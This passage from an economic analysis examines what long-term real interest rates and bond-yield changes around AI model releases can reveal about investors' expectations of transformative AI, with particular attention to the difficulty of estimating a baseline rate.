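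If the 30-year yield is 1.5 points above the baseline, investors must think there is at least a 36% chance of arrival within 30 years. Conversely, a 50% chance of arrival within 30 years can add at most $\ln 2/30$, or 2.3 points, to the 30-year yield, however good or bad the consequences. A 50% chance within ten years can add at most 6.9 points to the ten-year yield.

The bound works in one direction only. A yield well above the baseline requires a high probability of arrival, but a yield equal to the baseline gives a lower bound of zero, which excludes nothing. Anyone who wants to argue from low yields to long timelines also has to limit what money is worth after arrival. If a payment keeps an average fraction $R$ of its baseline value when AI arrives, the probability is

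$$P(\text{arrival by } T) = \frac{1-Q}{1-R}.$$

This is the same problem as with default and recovery. In the example with 30% growth, $Q$ is 0.674. That price implies a probability of 33% if $R = 0$, which is the lower bound, 36% if $R = 10\%$, which is the probability assumed in the example, and 58% if $R = 43\%$. Merrick could estimate recovery on Russian debt by comparing several bonds, but here $R$ comes from an assumption about growth and $\gamma$. The strict definition of transformative AI helps because it restricts attention to outcomes where $R$ is small.

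### Thirty-year yields under published forecasts

In their post, Chow and colleagues started from forecasts of AI and calculated the interest rates they imply. They took the yearly probability of AI arriving from Cotra's 2022 forecast: 2% until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052. They assumed that AI would cause extinction in 15% of cases and raise growth to 30% a year in the rest, and that growth would be 1.8% a year without AI. Their model gives a 30-year real rate of 2.8% with no prospect of AI and 5.9% with Cotra's probabilities. The actual US rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022.

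| Forecast | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

The last two figures exceed the ceiling of 2.3 points for a 50% chance because Chow and colleagues keep the yearly probability the same after 2032 or 2027. The chance of arrival within the full 30 years is therefore about 88% in one case and 98% in the other. An investor who thought AI would arrive within ten years or not for a very long time would affect the 30-year rate much less.

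The ten-year yield is therefore a clearer test of short timelines. With $\gamma = 1$, a constant hazard that gives a 50% chance of 30% growth starting within ten years would put the ten-year yield 4.4 points above the baseline. The US ten-year real yield was also 1.6% at the end of 2022, so the baseline would have had to be about −2.8%. That is hard to believe, which supports the post's conclusion that markets then gave very little weight to arrival within ten years, if the smoothing rule is right. The test is much weaker for a 10% chance, which would add only about 0.7 points.

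In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on 31 March 2026, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within its historical range. Halperin takes this as evidence against 30% growth arriving soon, but adds that a rise in growth to 5% would be hard to detect in interest rates. The bond calculation is therefore most informative about the extreme scenario Chow and colleagues designed it for.

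### Dating the arrival with forward rates

A single yield cannot show when investors expect AI to arrive. A hazard of 1.67% a year for 30 years and a hazard of 5% a year confined to the second decade both give a 39% chance of arrival within 30 years. If arrival means extinction, both also add 1.67 points to the 30-year yield, but the forward rates would differ.

When money is worthless after arrival, $Q$ equals the survival probability. The forward rate between two dates then exceeds its baseline by the average hazard rate between those dates. We can therefore infer the risk of arrival in each period from forward rates, just as we can infer the risk of default in each period from credit default swaps of several maturities. The next table shows the case where all the risk of arrival falls in the second decade.

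| | Years 0–10 | Years 10–20 | Years 20–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed yearly hazard | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Rise in the forward rate if arrival means extinction | 0 points | 5.0 points | 0 points |
| Rise in the forward rate if arrival means 30% growth ($\gamma = 1$) | 0 points | 3.2 points | 1.7 points |

With extinction, the forward rates reproduce the assumed hazards exactly. With a growth jump, part of the effect shows up in the third decade, because people become rich over several years after AI arrives. At 28 percentage points of extra growth and $\gamma = 1$, a payment due about three and a half years after arrival is worth 63% less than in the baseline. An analyst who ignored this delay would date the arrival a few years too late. If growth picked up before transformative AI arrived, the estimated date would instead be too early.

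The method also needs bonds that mature after the dates in question. Halperin gives the example of the eventual death of the universe, which will certainly cause extinction but affects interest rates only at extremely distant maturities. The Federal Reserve's fitted real yield curve, which Chow and colleagues use for the United States, stops at 20 years. US inflation-linked bonds run to 30 years, so the yield on one bought in 2026 carries no information about what investors expect after 2056.

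A few bonds elsewhere run for longer. In autumn 2021 Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%, and Austria has a 100-year bond that yielded less than 3% when Chow and colleagues wrote their post. The Austrian bond is nominal, so its real yield depends on expected inflation over a century. Even at ordinary maturities, forward rates include term and liquidity premiums as well as expected interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?", warn that these premiums change over time and make forward real yields much harder to interpret.

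### Extinction and abundance look alike

Investors who expect extinction and investors who expect unlimited wealth both consider a distant bond payment worthless. Andrews and Farboodi represent this with a single random date after which owning assets makes no difference to anyone's welfare. The discount factor takes its usual form before that date and is zero afterwards. Bond prices don't reflect whether life after that date is wonderful or nonexistent, because owning one more bond would not change it.

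A 1% annual hazard of extinction and a 1% annual hazard of unlimited abundance therefore both raise yields by one percentage point, as does any mixture that adds up to 1%. Comparing two assets that pay on the same date does not distinguish the two hazards either. Andrews and Farboodi show that the ratio of the assets' prices depends only on what investors expect in worlds where money still has value. The chance of reaching a world where money has no value reduces both prices in the same proportion.

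The equivalence is not quite exact in the 30% growth case, because money keeps some of its value for a while. In the post by Chow and colleagues, changing the share of arrivals that cause extinction from none to all raises the 30-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. An analyst could easily mistake that half-point gap for a change in the baseline. Because the gap is so small, the analyst can estimate a date without knowing whether investors are hopeful or frightened, but can't tell from a high yield alone which outcome to prepare for.

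Other asset prices might show whether investors expect AI to be beneficial or deadly. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) also predicts high interest rates in both cases, but predicts that the owners of AI would gain from a beneficial arrival and that productive assets in general would lose value before a deadly one. It suggests that goods people can enjoy immediately would become expensive if people expected to die. That last sign looks unreliable, because people who expected to be rich soon would have the same reason to spend now. A high share price for AI companies is more informative, but only if investors expect wealth to be limited enough for profits still to be worth having.

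Ordinary optimism causes a further ambiguity. Andrews and Farboodi's forward-rate formula adds the growth term to the hazard of their random date. If $\gamma = 2$, an extra half point of expected growth raises the forward rate as much as an extra point of annual hazard. The forward rate could therefore be the same whether investors expected AI to make them moderately richer or expected a small chance of extinction.

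### How the AI case compares with the Confederate one

| Condition | Confederate bonds in Amsterdam | Real government bonds and AI |
|---|---|---|
| The event stops the contract from paying | Defeat removed the only debtor | The government may pay in full, but the holder no longer needs the money |
| The analyst knows what the holder is left with | Almost nothing | Nothing after extinction; after a growth jump, it depends on $\gamma$ and the new growth rate |
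| The discount rate comes from an asset that the event does not affect | British consols, roughly | No such asset exists, so the analyst has to estimate a baseline |
| Holders outlive the event and have a use for money | Dutch investors did, whoever won | Nobody survives an extinction, and nobody needs money in unlimited abundance |
| People trade the bond regularly | Almost 500 printed prices in under two years | Yes, up to 30 years in the United States, with no bonds beyond that |

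The strict definition of transformative AI keeps $R$ small, so the differences in how the event affects the contract and its holders are manageable. The discount rate is a much more serious problem.

The gap between a Confederate bond and a consol was so large that an error of one percentage point in the riskless rate barely changed the estimated chance of victory. But investors who think AI has a substantial chance of arriving within 30 years may add only one or two points to the 30-year yield, so a one-point error in the baseline can be as large as the effect being measured. Halperin quoted a 30-year real yield of 2.75% in March 2026. If the baseline is also 2.75%, the lower bound on the probability that AI arrives by 2056 is zero. The bound rises to 26% with a baseline of 1.75%, and to 36% with a baseline of 1.25%.

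## Separating AI from everything else in long-term interest rates

No market quotes the baseline rate, so analysts have to estimate it, and their estimates differ by about as much as the effect they are trying to measure.

### How far real yields have risen

Long-term real rates were low in January 2023, when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published *AGI and the EMH* (2023), the post that started this literature. The US 30-year real yield averaged 1.42% that month and the ten-year real yield averaged 1.29%, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED series *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026) and *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2025).

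Both are much higher now. The table's August figures come from the Federal Reserve's *H.15 Selected Interest Rates* (2026). The September averages come from *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2026) and *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 20-Year Constant Maturity* (2026), both in ALFRED, an archive that the St. Louis bank also runs.

| US real yield | January 2023 | 4 August 2026 | September 2026 |
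|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year | 1.29% | 2.40% | 2.64% |
| 20-year | about 1.35% (interpolated) | 2.75% | 2.92% |
| 30-year | 1.42% | 2.96% | about 3.1% (extrapolated) |

Since 2023, interest rates have risen more for distant years than for near ones. The ten-year yield rose by 1.1 percentage points between 2023 and August 2026, while the forward rate for the twenty years after those ten rose from about 1.5% to 3.2%. (These forward rates are approximate because the official yields are for bonds that pay interest before they mature.) A central bank fighting inflation mostly affects interest rates over the next few years, so it can't easily explain this pattern. A belief that AI will arrive in the 2040s could explain it, but so could a larger premium for holding long bonds.

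The rise during summer 2026 looks different. Between May and September the ten-year yield rose 0.6 percentage points, but the forward rate for the second decade rose only about 0.24. That fits the explanations in the financial press, none of which requires a change in beliefs about AI. *US 30-year yields hit highest level since 2007* (Banerjee, 2026) cited stalled talks on ending the US–Iran war and oil above $90 a barrel. *Why Treasury yields are ripping higher* (Phillips, 2026) cited fear of inflation and a strong early report on the economy in September. By the end of September the nominal 30-year yield had passed 5.61%, and *US 30-year treasury yield rises to highest level since 2002* (The Straits Times, 2026) also cited a heavy supply of corporate debt.

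Fear of inflation should raise nominal yields but not real ones, unless investors also expect the central bank to respond by keeping real rates high. Nominal and real yields moved in opposite directions in Britain between the end of March and the end of June 2026, so anyone tracking AI beliefs through nominal yields would have got the direction wrong. According to the *Quarterly Review* (2026) of the DMO, the office that manages the British government's debt, the average yield on ordinary government bonds fell from 4.79% to 4.64%, while the average real yield on inflation-linked bonds rose from 1.32% to 1.69%.

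At auctions that spring, Britain sold index-linked bonds maturing in 2049 at a real yield of 2.16% and bonds maturing in 2035 at about 1.5%. According to Chow and colleagues, the British ten-year real rate was −0.2% at the end of 2022, so it has risen by about 1.7 points, while the American rate has risen by 1.1. Explosive world growth or human extinction would affect lenders in both countries, so the extra half point or so in Britain probably has some local cause. The other 1.1 points may have one too.

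### What one percentage point does

In January 2025 the US 30-year real yield averaged 2.50%. Under the bound $P \ge 1 - e^{-(y-b)T}$, that yield implies a probability of at least 36% that transformative AI arrives within 30 years if the baseline is 1%, and at least 14% if the baseline is 2%.

Economists could defend several baselines. The table below tries four of them on the January 2025 yield and on that of August 2026.

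| Baseline | Rate | Lower bound at a yield of 2.50% | Lower bound at a yield of 2.96% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average 30-year yield, 2010–2019 | 1.06% | 35% | 43% |
| 30-year yield in January 2023 | 1.42% | 28% | 37% |
| Average ten-year yield, 2003–2007 | 2.06% | 12% | 24% |
| Chow and colleagues' model without AI | 2.8% | 0% | 5% |

An average from the 2010s is probably too low to use as a baseline, because the decade followed a financial crisis and central banks spent much of it buying bonds to hold long rates down. The years before the crisis look more normal, but FRED's 30-year series starts only in 2010, so a pre-crisis average has to use the ten-year yield. The model's 2.8% was nearly twice the actual yield in January 2023, which is a reason to distrust it as a baseline now.

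Differentiating the bound shows how errors carry over:

$$\frac{dP}{db} = -T\,(1-P).$$

Raising the baseline by a tenth of a percentage point lowers the inferred probability by up to three percentage points at 30 years and by at most one at ten years. Using shorter bonds does not really solve the problem, because the signal shrinks too. At any maturity, a one-point error in the baseline produces a one-point error in the inferred yearly hazard.

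An old yield can be a misleading baseline for a world without AI. The US 30-year real yield was −0.44% in November 2021 and 2.48% in October 2023. Someone who had used the 2021 figure as the baseline would have concluded in October 2023 that investors saw at least a 58% chance of transformative AI by 2053. ChatGPT was released between those dates, but US policy rates also had their sharpest rise in four decades. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin attributes the rise in long rates since the depths of the pandemic mainly to monetary policy and the fight against inflation.

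### What else is in a real yield

Instead of borrowing a baseline from the past, an analyst can try to build one from its parts. The yield on an inflation-linked government bond is roughly

$$y = \bar{s} + \tau + \ell + d - c,$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average real short-term rate that investors expect over the bond's life and $\tau$ is the term premium. The other parts are compensation for the bond being hard to sell, $\ell$, compensation for the risk of default, $d$, and the convenience yield, $c$, which investors give up because government bonds are safe and useful. The baseline is the sum of what these parts would be if nobody expected transformative AI.

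#### Expected short rates

Economists estimate $\bar{s}$ from surveys of forecasters or from models in which short rates drift back towards a neutral level. *Natural and Neutral Real Interest Rates* (Obstfeld, 2023) defines this level as the real rate below which monetary policy causes inflation and above which it causes deflation. Nobody observes it directly, and in mid-2023 estimates from models maintained at the New York and Richmond Federal Reserve banks differed by more than a percentage point. That difference alone could produce the swing from 36% to 14%.

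If the estimated neutral rate is too low, the baseline will be too low and the inferred probability of AI too high. The opposite error is harder to notice. These models estimate the neutral rate partly from recent interest rates, so if beliefs about AI have already pushed rates up, the estimate rises too, and the analyst subtracts the effect they are trying to measure.

#### The term premium

An ordinary long bond can lose a lot of value before it matures, and investors usually want to be paid for that risk. Economists call this compensation the term premium and estimate it as the part of the yield that expected short rates don't explain. *What were the drivers of UK long-term interest rates in 2025?* (Panigrahi and Sidhu, 2026), a Bank of England article, applies this method to the five-year rate starting five years ahead. Expected real policy rates hardly changed during 2025. The real term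 premium accounted for most of the movement in the five-year rate, which rose until September and then fell.

Their explanations have little to do with technology. Governments around the world were issuing a lot of debt, and trade policy and geopolitics made investors nervous. British pension funds, traditionally buyers of very long bonds, needed fewer of them because higher interest rates had improved their finances. Late in the year the debt office cancelled an auction of long bonds and announced that they would make up a smaller share of its issuance. Long yields fell, and market participants attributed much of the fall to these announcements. The Bank's own bond sales seem to have had only a modest effect, though Panigrahi and Sidhu stress how uncertain that estimate is.

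The method can't rule out that AI contributed to the 2025 rise. A statistical model in which short rates return to their historical average can't represent a belief that rates in the 2040s will be far above anything in its data. If investors came to believe this, long forward rates would rise, the model's expected short rates would stay near the old average, and the difference would appear as a higher term premium. Subtracting the whole estimated premium from a yield may therefore remove part of the AI signal, but leaving it in attributes the effect of fiscal worries to AI.

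Economists also disagree about the size of the premium. Two standard estimates for ten-year US bonds, from economists at the New York Fed and at the Federal Reserve Board, have at times differed by more than half a percentage point. With a 30-year yield of 2.5% and a baseline of 2%, a difference of half a percentage point in the premium changes the implied probability from 14% to either zero or 26%, depending on the direction.

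#### Illiquidity and the deflation floor

Inflation-linked bonds trade less than ordinary Treasuries, so buyers want a higher yield. An analyst can estimate the extra yield by combining a linked bond with a contract that swaps its inflation-linked payments for fixed ones. The package then pays the same dollars as an ordinary Treasury, so any difference in price measures the discount investors demand on the linked bond. Fleckenstein, Longstaff and Lustig found that this gap was more than 20 dollars per 100 of face value at its widest, in the 2008 crisis.

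Chow and colleagues consider distortions of this kind small enough, and perhaps stable enough, not to undermine comparisons over long periods. That seems reasonable in calm markets. But between August and November 2008, the US ten-year real yield rose from 1.68% to 2.89% even though the economy was collapsing and expectations of growth were not improving. Leaving illiquidity out of the baseline makes the inferred probability too high, especially in a panic.

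US linked bonds also have a feature that pushes the other way. At maturity the Treasury repays at least the original face value, even if consumer prices have fallen. This guarantee is worth very little when everyone expects inflation. But if investors thought AI would make prices fall by 1% a year for thirty years, the final repayment on a newly issued bond would buy about 35% more than the quoted real yield assumes, and they would accept a quoted yield up to a percentage point lower. This could partly offset the rise in yields that a belief in AI-driven abundance would otherwise cause. British linked bonds have no such floor, so a widening gap between the two countries' yields could in principle reveal the belief, but fiscal news moves that gap much more.

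#### The convenience yield

Banks, funds and foreign central banks accept a lower return on Treasuries partly because they can sell them in minutes or pledge them as collateral. Economists estimate how much lower by comparing Treasury yields with those on very safe private debt, or with a riskless return constructed from option prices. Krishnamurthy and Vissing-Jorgensen used the spread between corporate and Treasury yields and estimated an average of 0.73 percentage points between 1926 and 2008. Van Binsbergen, Diamond and Grotteria used option prices from 2004 to 2018 and got about 0.4 percentage points. Some of the gap may come from the different periods rather than the different methods, but it still shows that these estimates are imprecise.

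The direction of the error depends on where the baseline came from. A theoretical baseline such as the model's 2.8% contains no convenience yield, so it is too high for a Treasury and the inferred probability is too low. A baseline taken from an earlier year includes that year's convenience yield. If government debt has since become so plentiful that investors no longer pay extra for it, yields rise and the analyst mistakes the rise for an effect of AI. Panigrahi and Sidhu cite Isabel Schnabel of the European Central Bank, who argued in 2025 that a global "bond glut" was raising yields in this way.

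#### Default risk

Researchers usually estimate the default premium from credit default swaps. To make 62 countries comparable, Chow and colleagues estimate the probability of default over $T$ years as $1 - e^{-sT/(1-R)}$, where $s$ is the yearly swap spread and $R$ is the recovery rate, set at 60%. They then subtract the annual probability from the bond's yield.

Subtracting the annual chance of default appears to take off too much. For a spread of 40 basis points, the formula gives a 9.5% chance of default within ten years, or about 1% a year, so Chow and colleagues would subtract a full percentage point. But a holder who recovers 60% loses only 40% in a default, so the expected loss is about 0.4 points a year, the same as the spread. They report that their results keep the same sign and stay significant if they subtract the spread directly, so the choice matters little for their purpose,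 but it would matter for a baseline. An unnecessary deduction of 0.6 points can hide a 16% chance of AI arriving within thirty years, while ignoring default altogether makes AI look more likely than investors think it is.

Default risk may not be independent of AI either, since faster growth would make government debt easier to repay.

| Part of the yield | Effect on the yield | Inferred probability if the baseline omits it |
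|---|---|---|
| Term premium | Usually raises it | Too high |
| Illiquidity of linked bonds | Raises it | Too high |
| Deflation floor (US only) | Lowers it slightly | Too low |
| Convenience yield | Lowers it | Too low |
| Default risk | Raises it | Too high |

Some of these errors will cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly, and a remaining error of half a percentage point is enough to change the conclusion.

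### Do growth expectations move real yields at all?

Inferring AI timelines from long-term interest rates assumes that investors who expect faster growth demand a higher real rate. The smoothing rule predicts this, but the evidence is less settled than the theory.

Chow and colleagues compare real yields on inflation-linked bonds with growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years. Using American data from 1999, British data from 1985, Australian data from 1995 and Canadian data from 1991, they find a clear positive relationship. Their fitted line, which they warn against taking literally, predicts growth of 2.6% a year from the US ten-year real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022, and 0.7% from the British rate of −0.2%. Extending the line to the August 2026 yield of 2.40% gives growth of about 3.4% a year, which would be strong for a decade by recent standards but far from explosive.

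The sample has far fewer independent observations than annual data points. American data from 1999 to 2022 contain only two ten-year periods that do not overlap, and growth in the four countries tends to rise and fall together. Real rates and growth also both drifted down over these decades, as populations aged and much else changed, and any two series with a common trend would look related.

Chow and colleagues' survey evidence is better because it uses what forecasters expected at the time. The firm Consensus Economics has asked professional forecasters about growth and inflation over the next ten years, twice a year until 2014 and quarterly since then. Chow and colleagues use its data for 89 countries to test whether real rates rose when forecasters became more optimistic about growth. They use the real yield where a country has inflation-linked bonds, and elsewhere they subtract forecast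 inflation from the nominal yield.

Long-term interest rates rose by about half a point on average for each extra point of expected growth. The estimates run from about 0.2 to 1, depending on the measure and on whether the comparison spans consecutive surveys, two years or five. In the simplest model this coefficient is $\gamma$, so the data support the low end of the range that economists use. The value of $\gamma$ matters little when the arrival date is uncertain, because the yield then depends only weakly on it.

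Two features of the regressions limit what they can support. First, Chow and colleagues dropped cases where forecast growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, to keep out erratic observations. A jump in forecast growth from 2% to 30% would be 56 times as large as the biggest change they kept. Second, changes in growth forecasts explain only between 1% and 10% of the variation in changes in real rates. This is another form of the baseline problem, since most of what moves real yields in ordinary times is unrelated to expected growth, at least as forecasters report it.

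Chow and colleagues planned a third test, which would have come closest to showing cause and effect. It would have used announcements of valuable new patents as a source of good news about growth that was not caused by interest rates. The introduction to the 2023 version of their paper lists these patent shocks among its evidence, but the section on them is marked "In progress" and contains no results.

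#### Why other studies found no link

Other economists have found little evidence that real interest rates rise with growth. James Hamilton and colleagues found only a tenuous relationship between growth and the equilibrium real rate. Kurt Lunsford and Kenneth West, using US data mostly from 1890 to 2016, did not find that safe real rates were higher when productivity grew faster. Paul Schmelzing's archival series, which goes back to the Middle Ages, shows real rates falling for centuries, even through the Industrial Revolution, which raised growth permanently.

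Chow and colleagues reply that much of this work measures the real rate badly. A common method takes a nominal rate and subtracts an inflation forecast that a simple model extrapolates from past inflation. In September 2023 this would have produced a forecast close to the US inflation rate at the time, 3.7%, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%, understating the real rate by about one percentage point. They also object to using short-term rates. When a central bank raises them, growth slows for a while, so over a business cycle high real rates go with low growth even if the link is positive over decades.

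The point about maturities is persuasive against studies of short rates. The point about inflation is weaker, because random errors in measuring the real rate would blur a positive relationship but not remove it, unless the errors were systematically related to growth. Neither point does much to answer the evidence from Schmelzing's series, which covers long-term debt. Chow and colleagues attribute that evidence partly to default risk, noting that his real rates jump during the Napoleonic Wars, when lenders had good reason to doubt that governments would repay. They also suggest that people may have become more patient over the centuries.

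Both suggestions are plausible. But if patience and default risk can outweigh the effect of the industrial revolution for two hundred years, they can certainly shift a baseline by one percentage point in twenty years. Growth and real rates are probably linked, and a firm expectation of 30% growth would be hard to miss. The historical evidence gives much less support for inferring anything from a rise of one or two points.

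### Borrowing to build data centres

AI can raise real yields even if nobody expects it to transform the world. Companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, and the money has to come from people who would otherwise have spent it or lent it elsewhere. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin mentions a single Meta bond issue of about $27 billion and says that such borrowing is probably already pushing up interest rates. The Straits Times reported the supply of corporate debt as a cause of September's sell-off, which suggests that bond traders agree.

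A rough calculation, using invented but not extreme figures for demand and supply, shows how large the effect could be. Suppose AI investment raises the demand for funds by 1% of world output, and each extra point on the real interest rate leads savers and other borrowers to free up funds worth 2% of output. The real rate then has to rise by half a point. If investors expect the boom to last five years, it adds less than a tenth of a point to the 30-year yield, and an analyst who mistook this for fear or hope about AI would infer a probability of about 2.5%. If they expect it to last thirty years, it adds the full half point, and the analyst would infer 14%.

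People can lend this money without strong views about AI, as long as they believe that Meta will repay them and that the money will still be valuable to them when it does. A lender who thought extinction or unlimited wealth was likely before the bond matured would have good reason to refuse an ordinary interest rate. Heavy borrowing at moderate real yields therefore suggests that executives expect large profits from AI and that lenders expect a fairly normal future.

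Forward rates can help tell the two effects apart. A construction boom should mostly raise forward rates for the years when companies are building, whereas an expected arrival of transformative AI in the 2040s should mostly raise forward rates for the 2040s. The rise in distant forward rates since 2023 therefore seems harder to attribute to data centres than the total rise in rates, though a larger term premium could also explain it. Statistical controls are less reliable. An analyst might regress real yields on AI investment and attribute the unexplained part to belief about transformation. But companies invest most when expectations for AI are highest, so the regression would remove some of the effect of that belief along with the effect of borrowing.

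## Measuring how yields change when AI models are released

An analyst who can't pin down the baseline rate can look at changes in yields instead of their level. Write the real yield as $y = b + a$, where $b$ is the baseline and $a$ is whatever investors' beliefs about AI add to it. The change in the yield around a piece of AI news is then

$$\Delta y = \Delta a + \Delta b.$$

If the baseline stays constant over those few weeks, $\Delta b$ is zero and the whole change comes from beliefs about AI. For example, if the 30-year real yield falls from 2.50% to 2.40%, the AI part has fallen by 0.10 percentage points, whether the baseline is 1% or 2%.

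However, a change in yields shows only how much investors revised their beliefs. A fall of 0.10 percentage points could mean that the annual hazard went from 0.5% to 0.4%, or from 3% to 2.9%.

The baseline also moves, because news about inflation and government borrowing arrives all the time. The result of any single episode could therefore be a coincidence, which makes it nearly useless as evidence. In mid-October 2026 the ten-year nominal yield fell 9 basis points in a day, to 5.10%, even though two inflation reports had just come in higher than expected. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) links the fall to fears about AI. Three weeks later AI shares fell sharply. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) treats that sell-off as a natural experiment and finds essentially no effect on long yields.

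Averaging over many pieces of AI news reduces the noise from other news, as long as the other news does not systematically arrive at the same time, but it takes a lot of averaging. If a yield typically moves 6 basis points a day for unrelated reasons, those moves accumulate to about 46 basis points over 60 trading days. Averaging over 30 separate 60-day periods reduces the noise to about 8.5 basis points, and using 30-day periods instead reduces it to 6.

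### Thirty release dates and overlapping windows

Andrews and Farboodi treat the release of new AI models as news. The July 2026 version of their study covers 30 dates, from the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to that of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. The dates mark major updates to the flagship models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Andrews and Farboodi chose these labs because their models appeared most consistently near the top of Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. GPT-4 and Claude 1 came out on the same day, so they count as one date.

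Some outsiders see a model before the public does. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had access to GPT-4.5 a week early, and the British and American AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. Andrews and Farboodi therefore start measuring before each release. They use one window of 15 trading days on each side of the release and another of 30 trading days (about six weeks) on each side. They prefer the longer one.

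In simple averages, nominal Treasury yields fall by more than 10 basis points at some maturities and are still lower six weeks after the release. But these averages count many days more than once. Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, when a typical trading day lay inside nearly four of the longer windows. To separate the releases, Andrews and Farboodi follow a method from Björkegren and run a regression on daily changes in yields:

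$$\Delta y_t = \sum_{\tau}\sum_{j=-w}^{w} \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\{t=\tau+j\} + \varepsilon_t.$$

Here $\tau$ runs over the release dates, $w$ is 15 or 30, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{t=\tau+j\}$ equals one if day $t$ comes $j$ trading days after release $\tau$. The coefficient $\alpha_j$ is the typical change in the yield $j$ trading days after a release. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, three trading days after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The regression models that day's change as $\alpha_0$ for GPT-4.5 plus $\alpha_3$ for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, plus similar terms for other nearby releases. The sum of all the $\alpha_j$ is the total change over the window.

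This correction is exact only if every release has the same effect and the effects add up. If GPT-4 mattered far more to investors than Grok 1.5, the estimate for one day would include some of the effect from other days. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge this and argue that, with so much overlap, an imperfect correction is better than none.

### Three tests and what they assume

With only 30 dates, the usual formulas for statistical significance are unreliable. Andrews and Farboodi use three tests that remain valid in small samples, each relying on a different assumption.

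The permutation test replaces the real release dates with random trading days, keeping the number in each year the same, and reruns the regression 5,000 times. The p-value is the share of random draws that give an estimate at least as extreme as the real one, doubled to allow for moves in both directions. The test assumes that, within a year, a lab is as likely to release a model on one trading day as on another. This assumption would be wrong if labs timed releases to suit the markets, or hurried to release a model because a rival had just done so.

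The time-shift test allows for the possibility that labs react to each other. Andrews and Farboodi keep the real release dates and slide the whole series of yields by up to 199 trading days in either direction, so that the releases line up with the wrong yields. They check how often a misaligned series produces an equally large change. This requires the statistical behaviour of yield changes to be the same throughout, which is a strong assumption because the Federal Reserve went from raising rates rapidly to cutting them during the period. The test also requires 199 trading days of data after the last release, so they drop every release after 7 July 2025, which leaves 22 of the 30 dates and makes a real effect harder to detect.

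The third test is a rank correlation. Andrews and Farboodi rank the releases once by how much yields changed and once by how much a public forecast of AI progress changed, then compare the two rankings. To judge whether the match is closer than chance, they shuffle one ranking 5,000 times. The test assumes that every ordering would be equally likely if yields and forecasts were not linked. That is doubtful for releases only a day apart, such as Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Their windows are almost identical, so their yield and forecast changes are too. The 30 releases therefore provide fewer than 30 independent comparisons.

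A small p-value is therefore evidence that either releases are connected with yields or the test's assumption is false, or both.

Andrews and Farboodi report changes for seven maturities of nominal Treasuries and five of inflation-linked bonds, and some of these twelve could look unusual by chance. To correct for this, they compare the most extreme change across all the bonds with the most extreme change in each random draw.

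### Results for all thirty releases

The table gives uncorrected p-values for ten-year bonds and corrected p-values for all maturities together. A value below 0.05 is conventionally considered significant.

| | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year nominal Treasury | under 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Ten-year inflation-linked | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
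| All bonds, corrected | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |

The 15-day results look strong before correction, but after correction only the permutation test with the 15-day window is significant at the 5% level. With the 30-day window, neither test gives a significant result even at the 10% level.

Testing two windows gives the researcher two chances to find an effect. Andrews and Farboodi point out that doubling the smaller p-value is enough to correct for this, which gives 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test. They also give a reason to favour the shorter window: yields start to fall 10 to 15 days before a release, and the extra days mostly add noise. But they saw this pattern in the same data, so it isn't an independent reason. Taken alone, the pooled results are only suggestive evidence that yields fall around AI releases.

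### Releases that shortened or lengthened forecasts

A release can be good or bad news about the pace of AI progress, and pooling the two could hide an effect. To separate good news from bad, Andrews and Farboodi use a question on Metaculus, a website where volunteers make probability forecasts. The question asks when someone will first announce a general AI system, defined as a single system that passes a demanding Turing test, has general robotic abilities and does well on a set of knowledge tests. They check whether the median forecast date moved earlier or later in the 15 trading days on either side of each release. It moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13.

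The fall in yields comes almost entirely from the 17 releases that shortened the forecast.

| | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast shortened: ten-year inflation-linked | under 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Forecast shortened: all bonds, corrected | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Forecast lengthened: ten-year inflation-linked | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
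| Forecast lengthened: all bonds, corrected | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A significant result for one group and an insignificant result for the other do not prove that the groups differ, especially with so few releases in each. The rank correlation is better evidence, because it also uses the size of the forecast changes. With the 15-day window, the correlation for the ten-year inflation-linked yield is 0.61, so yields tended to fall most when forecasters brought the date forward most. The corrected p-value across all bonds is 0.003. With the 30-day window, the correlation drops to 0.22 and the corrected p-value rises to 0.441.

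The direction is the opposite of what the smoothing rule predicts for news that brings transformative AI closer.

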